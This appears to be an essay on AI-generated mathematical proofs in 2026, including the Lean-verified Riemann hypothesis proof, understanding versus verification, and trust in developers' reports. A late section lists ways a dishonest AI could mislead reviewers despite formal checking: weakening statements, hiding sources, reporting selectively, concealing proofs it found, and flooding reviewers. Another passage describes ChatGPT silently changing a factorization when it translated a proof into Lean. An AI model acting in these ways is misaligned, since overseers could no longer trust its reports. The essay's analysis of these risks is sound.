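Bloom asks whether an AI proof has taught mathematicians something new, and nobody can answer that until somebody understands the proof. In late November 2026, mathematicians did not yet understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Knowing that a theorem is true is different from knowing why. For example, the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A Lean proof can certify this for every *n* without showing the reader why it holds. But if you arrange the numbers as a square of dots, each odd number is the L-shaped border that enlarges one square to the next. Someone who sees this can try the same with a cube, whose successive shells contain 1, 7, 19 and 37 small cubes, and find that the first *n* shells add up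 to *n*³, a theorem that the certificate for squares does not suggest.

The kernel's result does not depend on whether anyone understands the argument. In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, whose ideas people can grasp and reuse. The kernel's inability to check for understanding mattered less when people produced both kinds of proof together, because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without having some of the ideas first.

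On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a valid proof that nobody could read. The same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a readable 940-page draft on the same theorem by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI, but it turned out not to be a proof. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents translated the draft into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

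### Proof as a message

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process. A mathematician with a new proof first tells colleagues. If they find it believable, the author circulates a draft and sends it to referees. Readers grow more confident in the proof as they restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it elsewhere. Other mathematicians also catch mistakes. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

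The three computer scientists were mainly arguing against the formal verification of computer programs. They thought a verification could never go through this process, because nobody would read it, and that people could only believe it "blindly, as a pure act of faith". They imagined a programmer who gives 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and returns to find a 20,000-line verification and the message "VERIFIED". They predicted that this message would never appear for real programs.

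Lean has now in effect produced that message for a proof 850 times as long. Nobody had read Alpöge's 17 million lines, yet within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. They gave their reasons, and other people repeated the checks. So De Millo and colleagues were wrong to think that people must read a formal proof before they can reasonably believe it, at least when the theorem has a short, fixed statement. Large programs keep changing and have sprawling specifications, so this proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't settle the argument about software.

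Much of their account still holds for how people come to understand a proof, which is by restating, generalizing and reusing it. A kernel does none of this. There was also a social process in November, but people used it to examine the checkers and the definition of the zeta function, not the argument. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who replied to the 1979 paper in a *Letter to the Editor*, credits it with excellent observations but thinks it drew wrong conclusions about verification, and the case of the Riemann hypothesis supports him on both points.

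### Progress as human understanding

The geometer William Thurston made the best-known case for understanding in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). He wrote that mathematicians' job is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of it. Many mathematicians were unhappy when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a massive computer calculation. Thurston thought that few of them doubted the result, and that they wanted a proof people could understand.

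Thurston uses the derivative to show how understanding works. People can think of it as the slope of a tangent, a rate of change, the best linear approximation to a function, or what a curve looks like under stronger and stronger microscopes. These ways of thinking lead to different ideas, but the differences start to vanish once somebody turns them into a precise formal definition.

Thurston also wrote the essay to defend his own standards of proof. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticized mathematicians who announce results without complete proofs, and had used his work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget this. Thurston expected that computers would one day help people write formal mathematics, but he considered formal proofs "mostly irrelevant" for the time being because mathematicians already had good ways of checking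 each other's work.

That last claim is out of date, since a kernel now checks long proofs far more reliably than a referee does. The stronger objection is to his measure of success. On November 20, hardly anyone could think more clearly about prime numbers than the day before, so by Thurston's measure Alpöge's proof had achieved almost nothing. Yet thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they became unconditional that day. This is real progress, and it did not depend on anyone understanding the proof.

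In their *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn also wrote that Thurston was so powerful a mathematician that he should be careful about assuming that what worked for him would work for others. His own essay gives this some support. Readers of his lecture notes told him that the notes were inspiring, but that their seminar had spent three weeks working out the details of a single section. A complete formal proof would have been useful to them.

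Thurston's best evidence is what happened to the theory of foliations, his first subject. He proved a series of dramatic theorems in papers that were hard to read without his background. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising students to stay out of the field because he was "cleaning it out". Thurston thought that plenty of good questions remained, but that people had lost both a way to enter the field and the chance to earn credit.

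In September 2026, Tao worried that an AI-generated solution could spoil the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances. The problem matters little for practical calculations about fluids, so much of its value lies in the ideas people would develop while solving it.

So far, how well people understand a proof seems to depend on what its authors release. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three results from November 20 by how well people have digested them. The best digested is a proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu that the Euler equations can break down without an outside force. They used AI heavily, but wrote a readable paper as well as Lean code. Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof of the same for Navier–Stokes ranks second, because its strategy is broadly clear but the paper still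 needs work. The Riemann hypothesis result ranks last.

### Proofs as carriers of methods

The philosopher Yehuda Rav went further than Thurston in *Why do we prove theorems?* (1999), arguing that mathematical knowledge is mainly in the proofs and that theorems are mostly labels for finding one's way around them. Even a wrong proof can be a source of new concepts. For example, Heawood used the method of Kempe's proof to show that five colours are always enough, and Appel and Haken later built on it in their own proof.

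Rav also distinguished proofs from derivations, which are chains of formal steps. According to *Epistemic Value of Proof*, the usual argument for this distinction is that formal proofs are only strings of symbols, while informal ones have further content that comes from knowledge of the subject. On this view, Alpöge's code certifies a label and leaves out most of what mathematicians want.

But people have already extracted methods from the code. Within ten days, the company Axiom extended the argument to zeta functions of whole families of number fields, although its result depends on three published theorems that it has not formalized. This would be hard to explain if the code contained no methods. Alpöge's note, which names the main ideas, may have helped, and AI systems did much of the reading. Rav seems right that the methods are the most valuable part, but a derivation can contain them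 in a form that is very hard for people to use.

### Explaining the Riemann hypothesis proof

Alpöge's note is four pages long. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge writes openly that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Alpöge and Claude drafted a version in ordinary prose, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he decided not to publish it. The Lean code contains no comments.

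According to the note, the argument descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for equations over finite number systems. The method limits the number of solutions by constructing a nonzero polynomial that has every solution as a zero repeated *m* times. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so there can be at most *d*/*m* solutions. Good enough bounds of this kind prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves.

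Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a zero that repeats *m* times. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating the repetition with a long chain of theta lifts, which turn functions attached to one group of symmetries into functions attached to another. A specialist would know from this roughly where to look, but it is far from an explanation of why the proof works.

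Rubinstein produced the first substantial guide, with Claude, Codex and Gemini. It grew from 164 pages on November 21 to 265 the next day. It covers only the zeta function, not the Dirichlet L-functions, and he tries to present the proof in the style of classical number theory. In the guide, the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers, together with two estimates proved there from published theorems.

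The guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical terms. It proves none of them outright, and it identifies what it takes from the Lean code. It also works through the simplest case in full and lists what remains to be written up. A reader can therefore learn why the inequality implies the Riemann hypothesis, but has to rely on Lean for the inequality itself, which is where most of the difficulty seems to be.

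Sernau's shortened proof of November 25 gave people a better starting point for understanding the argument. It comes in a compact edition and a "readable" one, which has about 300,000 lines and a reading guide. The readable edition is four times as long as the compact one, so a shorter proof isn't necessarily easier to understand. By November 30, Rubinstein had written a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, with Claude drafting, had written a 73-page account that includes a precise list of the steps still taken on trust. Bartosz Naskręcki had built an interactive atlas that links the argument to the code line by line. Nobody had yet published a complete proof in ordinary mathematical language.

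In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, a lecture he gave four months before the announcement, Tao (2026) describes this work as part of solving a problem. After people generate and verify a proof, they still have to explain it clearly, the community has to digest and accept it, and the result has to find its place in textbooks, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao expects AI to produce proofs faster than people can complete the later steps. He suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof no human can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it.

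By that standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was incomplete on November 20, and Alpöge's description of it suggests he would agree. The rule works well for journals, but it would be harmful if it stopped people from releasing code, because Rubinstein, Sernau and Adriazola could only start explaining the proof once they had the code. Alpöge plans a proper write-up and talks.

### The race to simplify

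The same work is under way on other AI proofs. OpenAI's October release included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column describes what happened next. These would be zeros of certain L-functions at real numbers very close to 1, far from the line where the functions' nontrivial zeros would all lie if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. Number theorists had tried to rule them out for decades.

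Within weeks, mathematicians were posting simpler and simpler versions. Ben Green of the University of Oxford worked one out in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model and wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Tao called it particularly elegant. Others used AI to refine Green's version, and Barreto got the proof down to three pages. He said he had been aiming for more elementary tools, and the proof became shorter as a result. That is a good reason to value its shortness, since a proof can also be short because it cites powerful theorems that few readers know.

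Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who wrote another version, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI system for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks more questions when he gets stuck. He compares this to asking a human author to explain a paper.

It is less clear who will explain the hundreds of results that are not famous. In *This is normal bad work*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Huiberts (2026) argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain it, including which steps are new, and that OpenAI neglected this duty in its October preprints. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) instead proposes giving a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of academic credit that mathematicians have traditionally earned by proving open problems. Both could help, but Sanderson's proposal seems more likely to work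 for AI proofs, because the person best able to explain one may have had no part in producing it.

### Is a Lean certificate an appeal to authority?

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes results that Lean has verified. But in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he argues that believing them on this basis is "basically an appeal to authority". Following the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, he describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic. He treats Lean as a mechanical skeptic, but thinks mathematicians also need to do their own doubting. Someone who tries and fails to picture a straight line crossing a circle three times, for instance, becomes convinced that it can't. Friedman says he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

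Mathematicians have never met this demanding standard for most of the results they use. Thurston describes learning as a graduate student that he could cite a theorem without reading its proof, as long as people in the field were comfortable with it. A Lean certificate is better evidence than that, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. Most readers who accept the certificate are still trusting an authority, but one that many people have tested. Friedman's argument is more convincing as a warning about what people lose if they stop doubting and studying proofs for themselves.

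People can also use a theorem correctly without understanding its proof. De Millo and colleagues mention Michael Rabin's test for whether a large number is prime, which runs a short calculation with randomly chosen numbers called bases. A prime passes every time, but a composite number fails for at least three-quarters of the bases, so a number that passes twenty times is almost certainly prime. If the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, the test doesn't need randomness, because every odd composite number *n* fails for some base up to 2(ln *n*)². For a 100-digit number, checking every base up to that limit takes at most about 106,000 calculations. Alpöge's proof covers exactly these L-functions. Other methods could already determine with certainty whether a number is prime, so this changes little in practice, but a programmer can now rely on the guarantee without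 knowing anything about the zeros of L-functions.

People already rely on things they can't explain. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) points out that nobody can look inside a neural network and say what insight lets it beat a chess grandmaster. But mathematicians want to go on to prove other theorems, and for that they usually need the method as well as the result.

AI may close much of the gap between verifying a proof and understanding it. After GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle solved Erdős problem 728, Tao wrote that he found the solution less interesting than the new ability to "rapidly write and rewrite expositions" of it. Readers could understand a verified proof much sooner if they could ask for it in the language of another field, or for more detail at a difficult step, provided the explanations were correct.

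### When the explanation is wrong and the proof is right

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how a sound Lean proof can accompany a false written one. They gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factors the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the factorization equals −1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this proof in Lean, it used the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and the code compiled. A user who took the compiled code as confirmation of the written proof would have been misled.

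They found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. One lemma solves an equation for an unknown function and bounds the solution's derivatives in terms of those of a given function *F*. The paper uses *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* to control *m* derivatives of the solution, while the closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5. The two proofs end in different infinite sums, and both sums converge, so the paper's stronger bound may well be correct, but the Lean code doesn't prove it. The paper and the code also give different bounds for a pressure term and reach them by different arguments.

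Bastounis and colleagues say that Lean has not checked OpenAI's written proof and that it needs ordinary peer review, but they do not say the proof is wrong. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That claim is about all possible texts, and a careful reader can still compare one paper with its code. Bastounis and colleagues did this themselves, and when they told ChatGPT which lemma worried them, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes.

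The Riemann hypothesis proof avoided this problem at first because, as Torres (2026) observes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, there was no written proof for the code to disagree with. The problem has returned now that AI systems are writing guides to the code. One early aid, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, is an interactive map that colours each file by its area of mathematics. An automatic classifier assigns the colours, and its results match a language model's reading of the file only about half the time. The map's creator discloses this, but someone who saw only a screenshot would not know.

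Readers can catch many such errors by trying simple cases, such as *x* = 0, or by comparing each lemma's conditions with those of the Lean theorem behind it. Naskręcki's atlas should make that comparison easier. Writers can also help by listing the gaps, as Rubinstein and Adriazola do, so that readers know which steps to question.

An explanation can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. In his lecture, Tao describes AI-written mathematics that dwells on trivialities and rushes through the most interesting steps, or that makes hard and routine steps look equally easy. Human authors tend to leave signs of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down. Comparing the text with the Lean code won't restore those signs. Kerr's habit of filling in the details himself is a better test, because a reader who has found the key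 step can usually say what would go wrong without it.

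## Which judgments still need a trusted author

A reader can test an explanation of a proof by filling in the details, as Kerr does, but this won't reveal how many other problems the AI system failed to solve or what people typed into it. For such facts the reader depends on a trusted author, meaning a person, institution or system whose word the reader accepts without being able to check it.

### The argument in steps

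A Lean proof removes the need for a trusted author in one judgment but not in the others. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Validity depends only on the formal statement, the proof, and the definitions and axioms in use. Anyone with the files can repeat the check, so the author's honesty makes no difference.
2. Relevance, novelty, attribution, significance and understanding depend on other facts, so they need other evidence.
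3. Some of that evidence is public, such as Mathlib's definitions and the published literature. A competent reader can examine it without relying on the author.
4. Some of it is private, such as the number of attempts, the prompts, the help people gave and the training data. Unless the author opens the records, the author's word is all there is.
5. Significance depends on expertise and values more than on hidden facts. For that, a reader needs a trusted judge more than a trusted author.

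The argument about validity assumes that the author has published the proof. On September 21, 2026, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI wrote that its newest model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company released the proofs on October 6. Until then, most readers had only its word that the proofs were valid.

Few people know enough to judge any particular result. Someone who knows no number theory can't tell whether Mathlib's zeta function is the right one, and has to trust somebody who can. That person can now be a specialist with nothing to gain, instead of the author, and other specialists can point out the specialist's mistakes in public. Most people who accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November relied on such specialists.

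A proof sometimes reveals facts that only its author would otherwise know, such as which sources it used. First Proof's referees could tell that one AI system had followed Schwartz's paper because its solution used his labels B, T, D and H. An author who wanted to hide the source would have changed the letters, so outsiders catch accidental failures to credit a source much more easily than deliberate ones.

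### Public and private evidence

The table applies the argument to each judgment. Provenance, the history of how people and machines produced a result, has its own row because most of the private evidence concerns it.

| Judgment | Evidence | Who can check it | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | The Lean files | Anyone with a large enough computer | The code of the kernels |
| Relevance | The formal statement, its definitions and the original question | A reader who knows Lean and the subject | What the questioner meant, if nobody can ask |
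| Novelty | Earlier mathematics, published or not | Specialists and literature searchers | That nobody has an unpublished proof |
| Attribution | Earlier papers with similar ideas | Specialists in the area | Whether the system took an idea from a source or found it independently |
| Provenance | Prompts, logs, failed runs, training data | The developer | Nearly everything |
| Significance | Later uses and experts' opinions | Experts, who may disagree | The judge's expertise and taste |
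| Understanding | Explanations, talks, answers to questions | Anyone able to follow the explanation | Little, because a listener can ask questions |

*From Solvers to Research* similarly sorts the evidence for a research claim under six headings. Outsiders can judge three of them largely from published material: whether the formal statement is faithful, what the verification covered, and whether the result is original and significant. They learn about two others, the workflow and resources used and the human contribution, mainly from whoever ran the system. The sixth, whether the files are available and others can reproduce the work, depends on what the developer chooses to release.

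### Successes without the failures

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and in October 2026 reported progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that OpenAI claims a full solution for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. On those figures, the model fully solved about 234 problems, or about 6% of those it received. A newspaper could accurately report either that AI had advanced hundreds of open problems or that it had failed on about nine in ten.

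Leech and colleagues rightly call the result "insanely impressive", but they add that an earlier OpenAI announcement put the success rate at 45%. The two rates can both be accurate if the second set of problems was harder, or if the model worked longer on each problem in the first. An outsider would need both sets of problems and a record of every run to decide between these explanations.

Because OpenAI published the figure of 4,000, readers can do the division. It gave no such number for its ten advances in August. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noticed this at once, writing that OpenAI had claimed a cost below $2,000 per solution but had not said how many problems had cost as much without being solved. A September Mastodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a rumour from the mathematician Frank Calegari's blog that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions.

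If the rumoured 2% success rate is right, each solution cost about 50 times as much as an attempt. OpenAI's announcement now says that finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computing, which seems to be the total for all ten, or $200 each. If failed attempts cost the same, each solution would have cost $10,000, or close to $100,000 using Willison's figure. Nobody outside the company can tell which of these numbers is right, even though all the proofs have Lean code.

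A valid proof stays valid no matter how many attempts failed before it, but the failures matter when judging how good the system is at mathematics. Companies publicize their results partly to support claims about that ability. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* warns that press releases and blog posts can turn particular mathematical tasks into misleading measures of a product's general reasoning.

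It is reasonable to ask companies to report their AI's failures, even though human mathematicians don't list their own. A mathematician who proves a theorem after nine dead ends usually claims only the theorem, but a company that shows ten solutions invites readers to expect the same on the next ten problems. Whether they should expect that depends on how many problems the AI failed to solve. Companies can publish this information, as Google DeepMind did when it gave the number of problems attempted in both its studies of Erdős problems, 700 in one and 353 in the other.

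For papers without Lean code, the number of failures also affects how likely the published results are to be correct. Suppose a model gives wrong answers to 3,600 problems, and the filter on its answers, whether human or automated, lets through one wrong answer in a hundred. About 36 wrong results will then be published, which would be nearly one in ten if there were 372 published results in total. If the model had been wrong only 36 times, the same filter would usually have let through none. The number of failures doesn't have this effect on papers checked by the kernel, which rejects wrong proofs however many the model submits.

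These error rates are invented, and the real ones may be much lower. Leech and colleagues report that by October 10 OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and they consider this normal for research mathematics. But errors can spread when one unchecked paper relies on another. The release's paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions concerns whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. It depends on two other new results from the release, and nobody had confirmed either at the time.

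### Claims that nobody can rerun

OpenAI also claimed that a single agent produced almost all the results from a single prompt, according to a *Scientific American* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). After the unit distance result in May, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post that a general model had found it without human input.

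*From Solvers to Research* distinguishes three ways to reproduce a result. Readers can rebuild the formal proof, which takes only a computer, or reconstruct the argument themselves, which takes expertise. They can also rerun the process that produced the result, the only one of the three that tests a claim of autonomy. A rerun requires the same model, prompt and tools. The October model is not public, and Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI released prompts for only ten of the proofs.

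Even an accurate statement that there was one prompt leaves out the prompt's wording, which can matter. When Kevin Barreto and Liam Price worked on Erdős problems with GPT-5.2, they found that the model made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer. Barreto told Quanta Magazine that they learned to prompt it in a way that amounted to "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is". A prompt can also include mathematical help, even if only the advice to look for a counterexample.

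A result credited to "one prompt" may have taken more than one run. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each run, 20 separate runs give it a 64% chance of solving it at least once. A developer could launch 20 agents with the same prompt, publish the one success, and truthfully report that a single agent had solved the problem from a single prompt. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but an outsider would need to know how many runs were made and how many succeeded before treating the claim as a measure of ability.

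Public models make such claims easier to test. Price solved problem 1196 with one prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro, a model anyone could pay to use. But a failed rerun proves little, because at a 5% success rate a sceptic would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one success. Once the solution is online, a successful rerun is also weak evidence, since the model may have looked it up or learned it in training. The cleanest test uses the original version of the model without web access, but companies often retire old versions.

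Training data is the most private evidence, since even the developer may be unable to tell which text gave the model an idea. This is why the dispute over the Navier–Stokes result was left unresolved.

### Forums and experts

Where the evidence is public, checking by users of the Erdős Problems website has become a good substitute for trusting authors. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted GPT-5.2's proof for problem 333 as a new result. Within hours, another user pointed to a 1977 paper that had already settled the problem. Barreto admitted the mistake, his second of this kind, and asked the site's members to search the literature more thoroughly. Nobody had to judge Barreto's honesty, because anyone could read the 1977 paper.

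The site's readers also don't need to trust anyone's qualifications. In November 2025 Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and never finished his master's degree in mathematics, posted an argument about problem 1102. Terence Tao thought it contained a flaw, but van Doorn convinced him over several messages that it was sound.

This kind of review depends on volunteers, and AI systems use up their time quickly. Quanta Magazine reports that Tao has stepped away from the Erdős problem community to focus on his own work. Bloom, who runs the site, complains of a growing number of papers of 100 to 200 pages whose authors had an AI write the proof, check it and write the paper. "No human has read it, and no human is going to read it," he says. Price says he lacks the background to verify his own solutions, and he relies on Barreto to help find mathematicians to check them. That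 works for a few striking results, but it would be much harder with several hundred.

Even a mathematician with a strong motive to read a paper may not get through it. In an October post, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University on a senior colleague who found that OpenAI had solved one of his favourite problems. He tried to read the paper and told her that, if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". If each of the 722 manuscripts took a specialist one working week to referee, the whole release would take one person about 15 years. Leech and colleagues quote a figure for how much computing the model used, which is an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result.

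Another substitute is to ask well-known experts to examine a result before its release. OpenAI did this for the unit distance problem, and published the proof with a companion paper in which nine mathematicians confirmed the argument, simplified it and assessed its importance. For a reader outside the field, this is much better evidence than the company's own opinion. The experts put their names to specific statements, and some praised the result more than others.

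A company that arranges such a paper also has some influence over who writes it, and experts without ties to the industry are becoming harder to find. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto wrote in the companion paper that the proof was "a really impressive piece of work". Two months later, on the day he won a Fields Medal, he announced that he was leaving academia for OpenAI. His move is no reason to doubt his assessment of a proof that anyone can inspect, but it shows why readers should prefer experts who give reasons that others can examine.

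The amount of expert work is a more serious limit, because assigning nine experts to each of 372 groups of results would require more than 3,300 assessments. Experts can confirm that a proof is correct and say how surprising it is, but they still have to rely on the company that ran the model for the claim that no person helped it.

Judging a theorem's significance takes expertise even when all the relevant facts are public. According to *About FrontierMath*, the research organization Epoch AI asks an editorial board of mathematicians to sort the problems in its open-problem benchmark into tiers of importance. A company's opinion of its own theorem adds little to the judgment of such experts, because the company has no private facts that would settle the matter and has a reason to exaggerate. Readers who know a judge's taste can allow for it, as they do with a familiar film critic.

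### Disclosure rules and outside tests

Where the evidence is private, the obvious remedy is to ask authors to publish it. The most detailed rules for this come from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Timothy Gowers, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten. According to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the members chose to form an independent group after OpenAI approached some of them about an external advisory board. They are unpaid for this work and have no power over any company's decisions.

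AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published a week before the October release, drew on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. It asks a laboratory to publish, for each result, the name of the model, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated computing cost. It also asks a laboratory that releases many results at once to explain how it chose the problems, and to report how many others of comparable difficulty its models tried and failed to solve.

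OpenAI followed some of this advice. It disclosed the total number of problems, about 4,000, but released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. AGMAI wants results deposited in a repository that no AI laboratory controls and that records every later change. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says it has put the results in a GitHub repository, with rules for revising papers, and is still exploring community-hosted alternatives. AGMAI had also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. TechSpot reports that OpenAI declined, saying it needs such tests to develop its tools.

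Readers still have to trust a company that discloses its number of failures, because the number comes from the company. But a dishonest author risks more by making a specific statement than by staying silent. An employee may contradict the statement, a leaked log may show that it is false, and outsiders can compare it with the company's other figures, as Leech and colleagues did with the rates of 9% and 45%. However, nobody can compel a company to follow disclosure rules.

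A company could make its figures more credible by committing to its list of problems before it starts. It could first publish only a digital fingerprint of the list, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and then release the list when the work ends. Anyone could confirm that the two matched, so the company couldn't quietly drop problems that its model had failed to solve. This wouldn't reveal how many times the model tried each problem, and a company might still publish fingerprints of several lists and release only the list with the best results.

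It is better still if outsiders choose the problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems in the first round of First Proof. Everyone therefore knew that the total was ten, but they still had to rely on OpenAI for the number of runs on each problem. Epoch AI's benchmark does the same on a larger scale. Its list of open problems gives a fixed "denominator", so people can see how often AI systems solve problems that mathematicians care about. When the benchmark's staff also run the models, as they did on the Erdős problems that Bloom selected, readers no longer have to take the company's word for the attempts and their cost.

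A benchmark that measures how good a released model is can't establish how an unreleased one found a particular proof. Companies try their newest models on thousands of problems months before outsiders can use those models, and the most important results so far have come from that period.

### AI reviewers

If there are too few readers, AI systems could do the reading. Price already gives a model's solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot, asks it to find mistakes, and repeats the process until the solution seems to hold up. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, and anyone can run one independently of the author.

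AI systems have a mixed record of checking proofs written in ordinary language. In December 2025 the checker inside Google DeepMind's Aletheia passed 212 of its 700 answers to Erdős problems, and at least 137 of those were fundamentally flawed. Even if all 488 answers it rejected were wrong, the checker let through at least 21.9% of the wrong answers (137 of 625). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* limits its benchmark to problems whose solutions a program can verify, because its designers think AI systems cannot yet evaluate advanced mathematical prose reliably enough.

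Models have improved a great deal since December 2025, and the error rate is probably much lower now, but the mistakes that remain tend to be subtler. A reviewer built on the same model as the author may miss the same errors the author does, just as lean4lean shared a bug with the official kernel.

AI reviewers are most useful when they produce something that others can check. If a reviewer translates a suspicious lemma into Lean and proves its negation, that settles the matter, whoever built the reviewer. People and their coding agents did this with Masullo's draft on the Riemann hypothesis in November, so nobody had to trust an AI's opinion of the draft. Similarly, a reviewer that doubts a claim of novelty can cite an older paper. A bare report that a reviewer found no problems is much weaker evidence, and people who write 200-page papers tend to offer this kind.

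No reviewer, human or artificial, can examine a log that the developer keeps private.

### Accepting proofs from an untrusted AI

In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* that people could safely use powerful AI systems without trusting them. An AI would write a program together with a formal proof that the program meets requirements people had specified. Finding the proof might take superhuman ability, but a much simpler program could check it. People would use the AI's program only if its proof passed the check, so the AI's motives would not matter.

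Pure mathematics is the clearest case in which people can accept a result without trusting its author. In 2026, nobody needed to know whether Claude is honest before accepting the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) divides its approach into three parts: a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces the proof. The guarantee is only as good as the world model and the specification. A theorem about prime numbers needs no world model, and its specification can be a single line. Software that controls a power station needs a world model as well as a specification, and a mistake in either could be disastrous. Mathematics is therefore the field where this method requires the least trust, and success there doesn't show that it will work as well elsewhere.

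The *Leiden Declaration* points out that computers can check formal proofs without human oversight, so developers can give their models practically unlimited feedback during training. It adds that developers often assume the skills learned this way will extend to general reasoning. Perhaps they will, but the kernel can still check only formal proofs. If a model that is excellent at proofs writes a history of the problem it has just solved, readers have no similar check on the history.

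Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) sets a stricter standard for accepting work. It presents the conclusions of 32 participants from universities, government and industry who met at Harvard in October 2026, and recommends that authors should understand a paper in detail and take responsibility for its claims unless they have clearly divided the roles among themselves. "Neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces this responsibility", it adds. Tegmark and Omohundro were asking when people can rely on a proved statement, while the summit participants were asking who should answer for a paper, which also contains claims about history, credit and importance, so the two positions conflict less than they may seem to.

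The low-trust argument is strongest for someone who needs only the truth of a fixed statement, such as a programmer who relies on the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a primality test. It is weaker for an editor or a funding agency. If every output had to pass the kernel, a dishonest system could still do the following:

- **Choose an easier statement.** A system that translates the question into Lean as well as answering it could drop a condition, or exploit a convention such as 1/0 = 0.
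- **Present old work as new.** It could formalize a proof from a forgotten thesis and leave out the reference.
- **Hide its sources.** It could take the main idea from a recent paper and change the notation so that specialists would be slower to recognize it.
- **Report selectively.** It could show ten successes and omit 490 failures. It could also conceal a proof that it had found, because no certificate shows that a system tried its best.
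- **Flood reviewers.** It could publish hundreds of papers, or proofs so long that nobody reads them.

Nobody has shown that an AI system has done any of these things to deceive mathematicians. The known cases look like carelessness, limited ability or overeager publicity by people. But the kernel accepted the proofs in the careless cases and would accept them in dishonest ones too, so deception of this kind would be possible.

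Comparator blocks the first trick if an independent person writes the challenge file in advance. Catching the others requires people or other AI systems to look at evidence that the kernel never receives.

### Are these failures cheap?

One reply is that none of this matters much compared with accepting a false theorem. Mathematicians build on each other's results, so a false one can undermine everything that depends on it. If a theorem is true but somebody else proved it first, the later work survives and only the credit needs correcting. These corrections have been quick. The claim about problem 333 lasted a few hours, and Kevin Weil's post about ten Erdős problems lasted only days. Anyone can add a missing citation to the next version of a paper.

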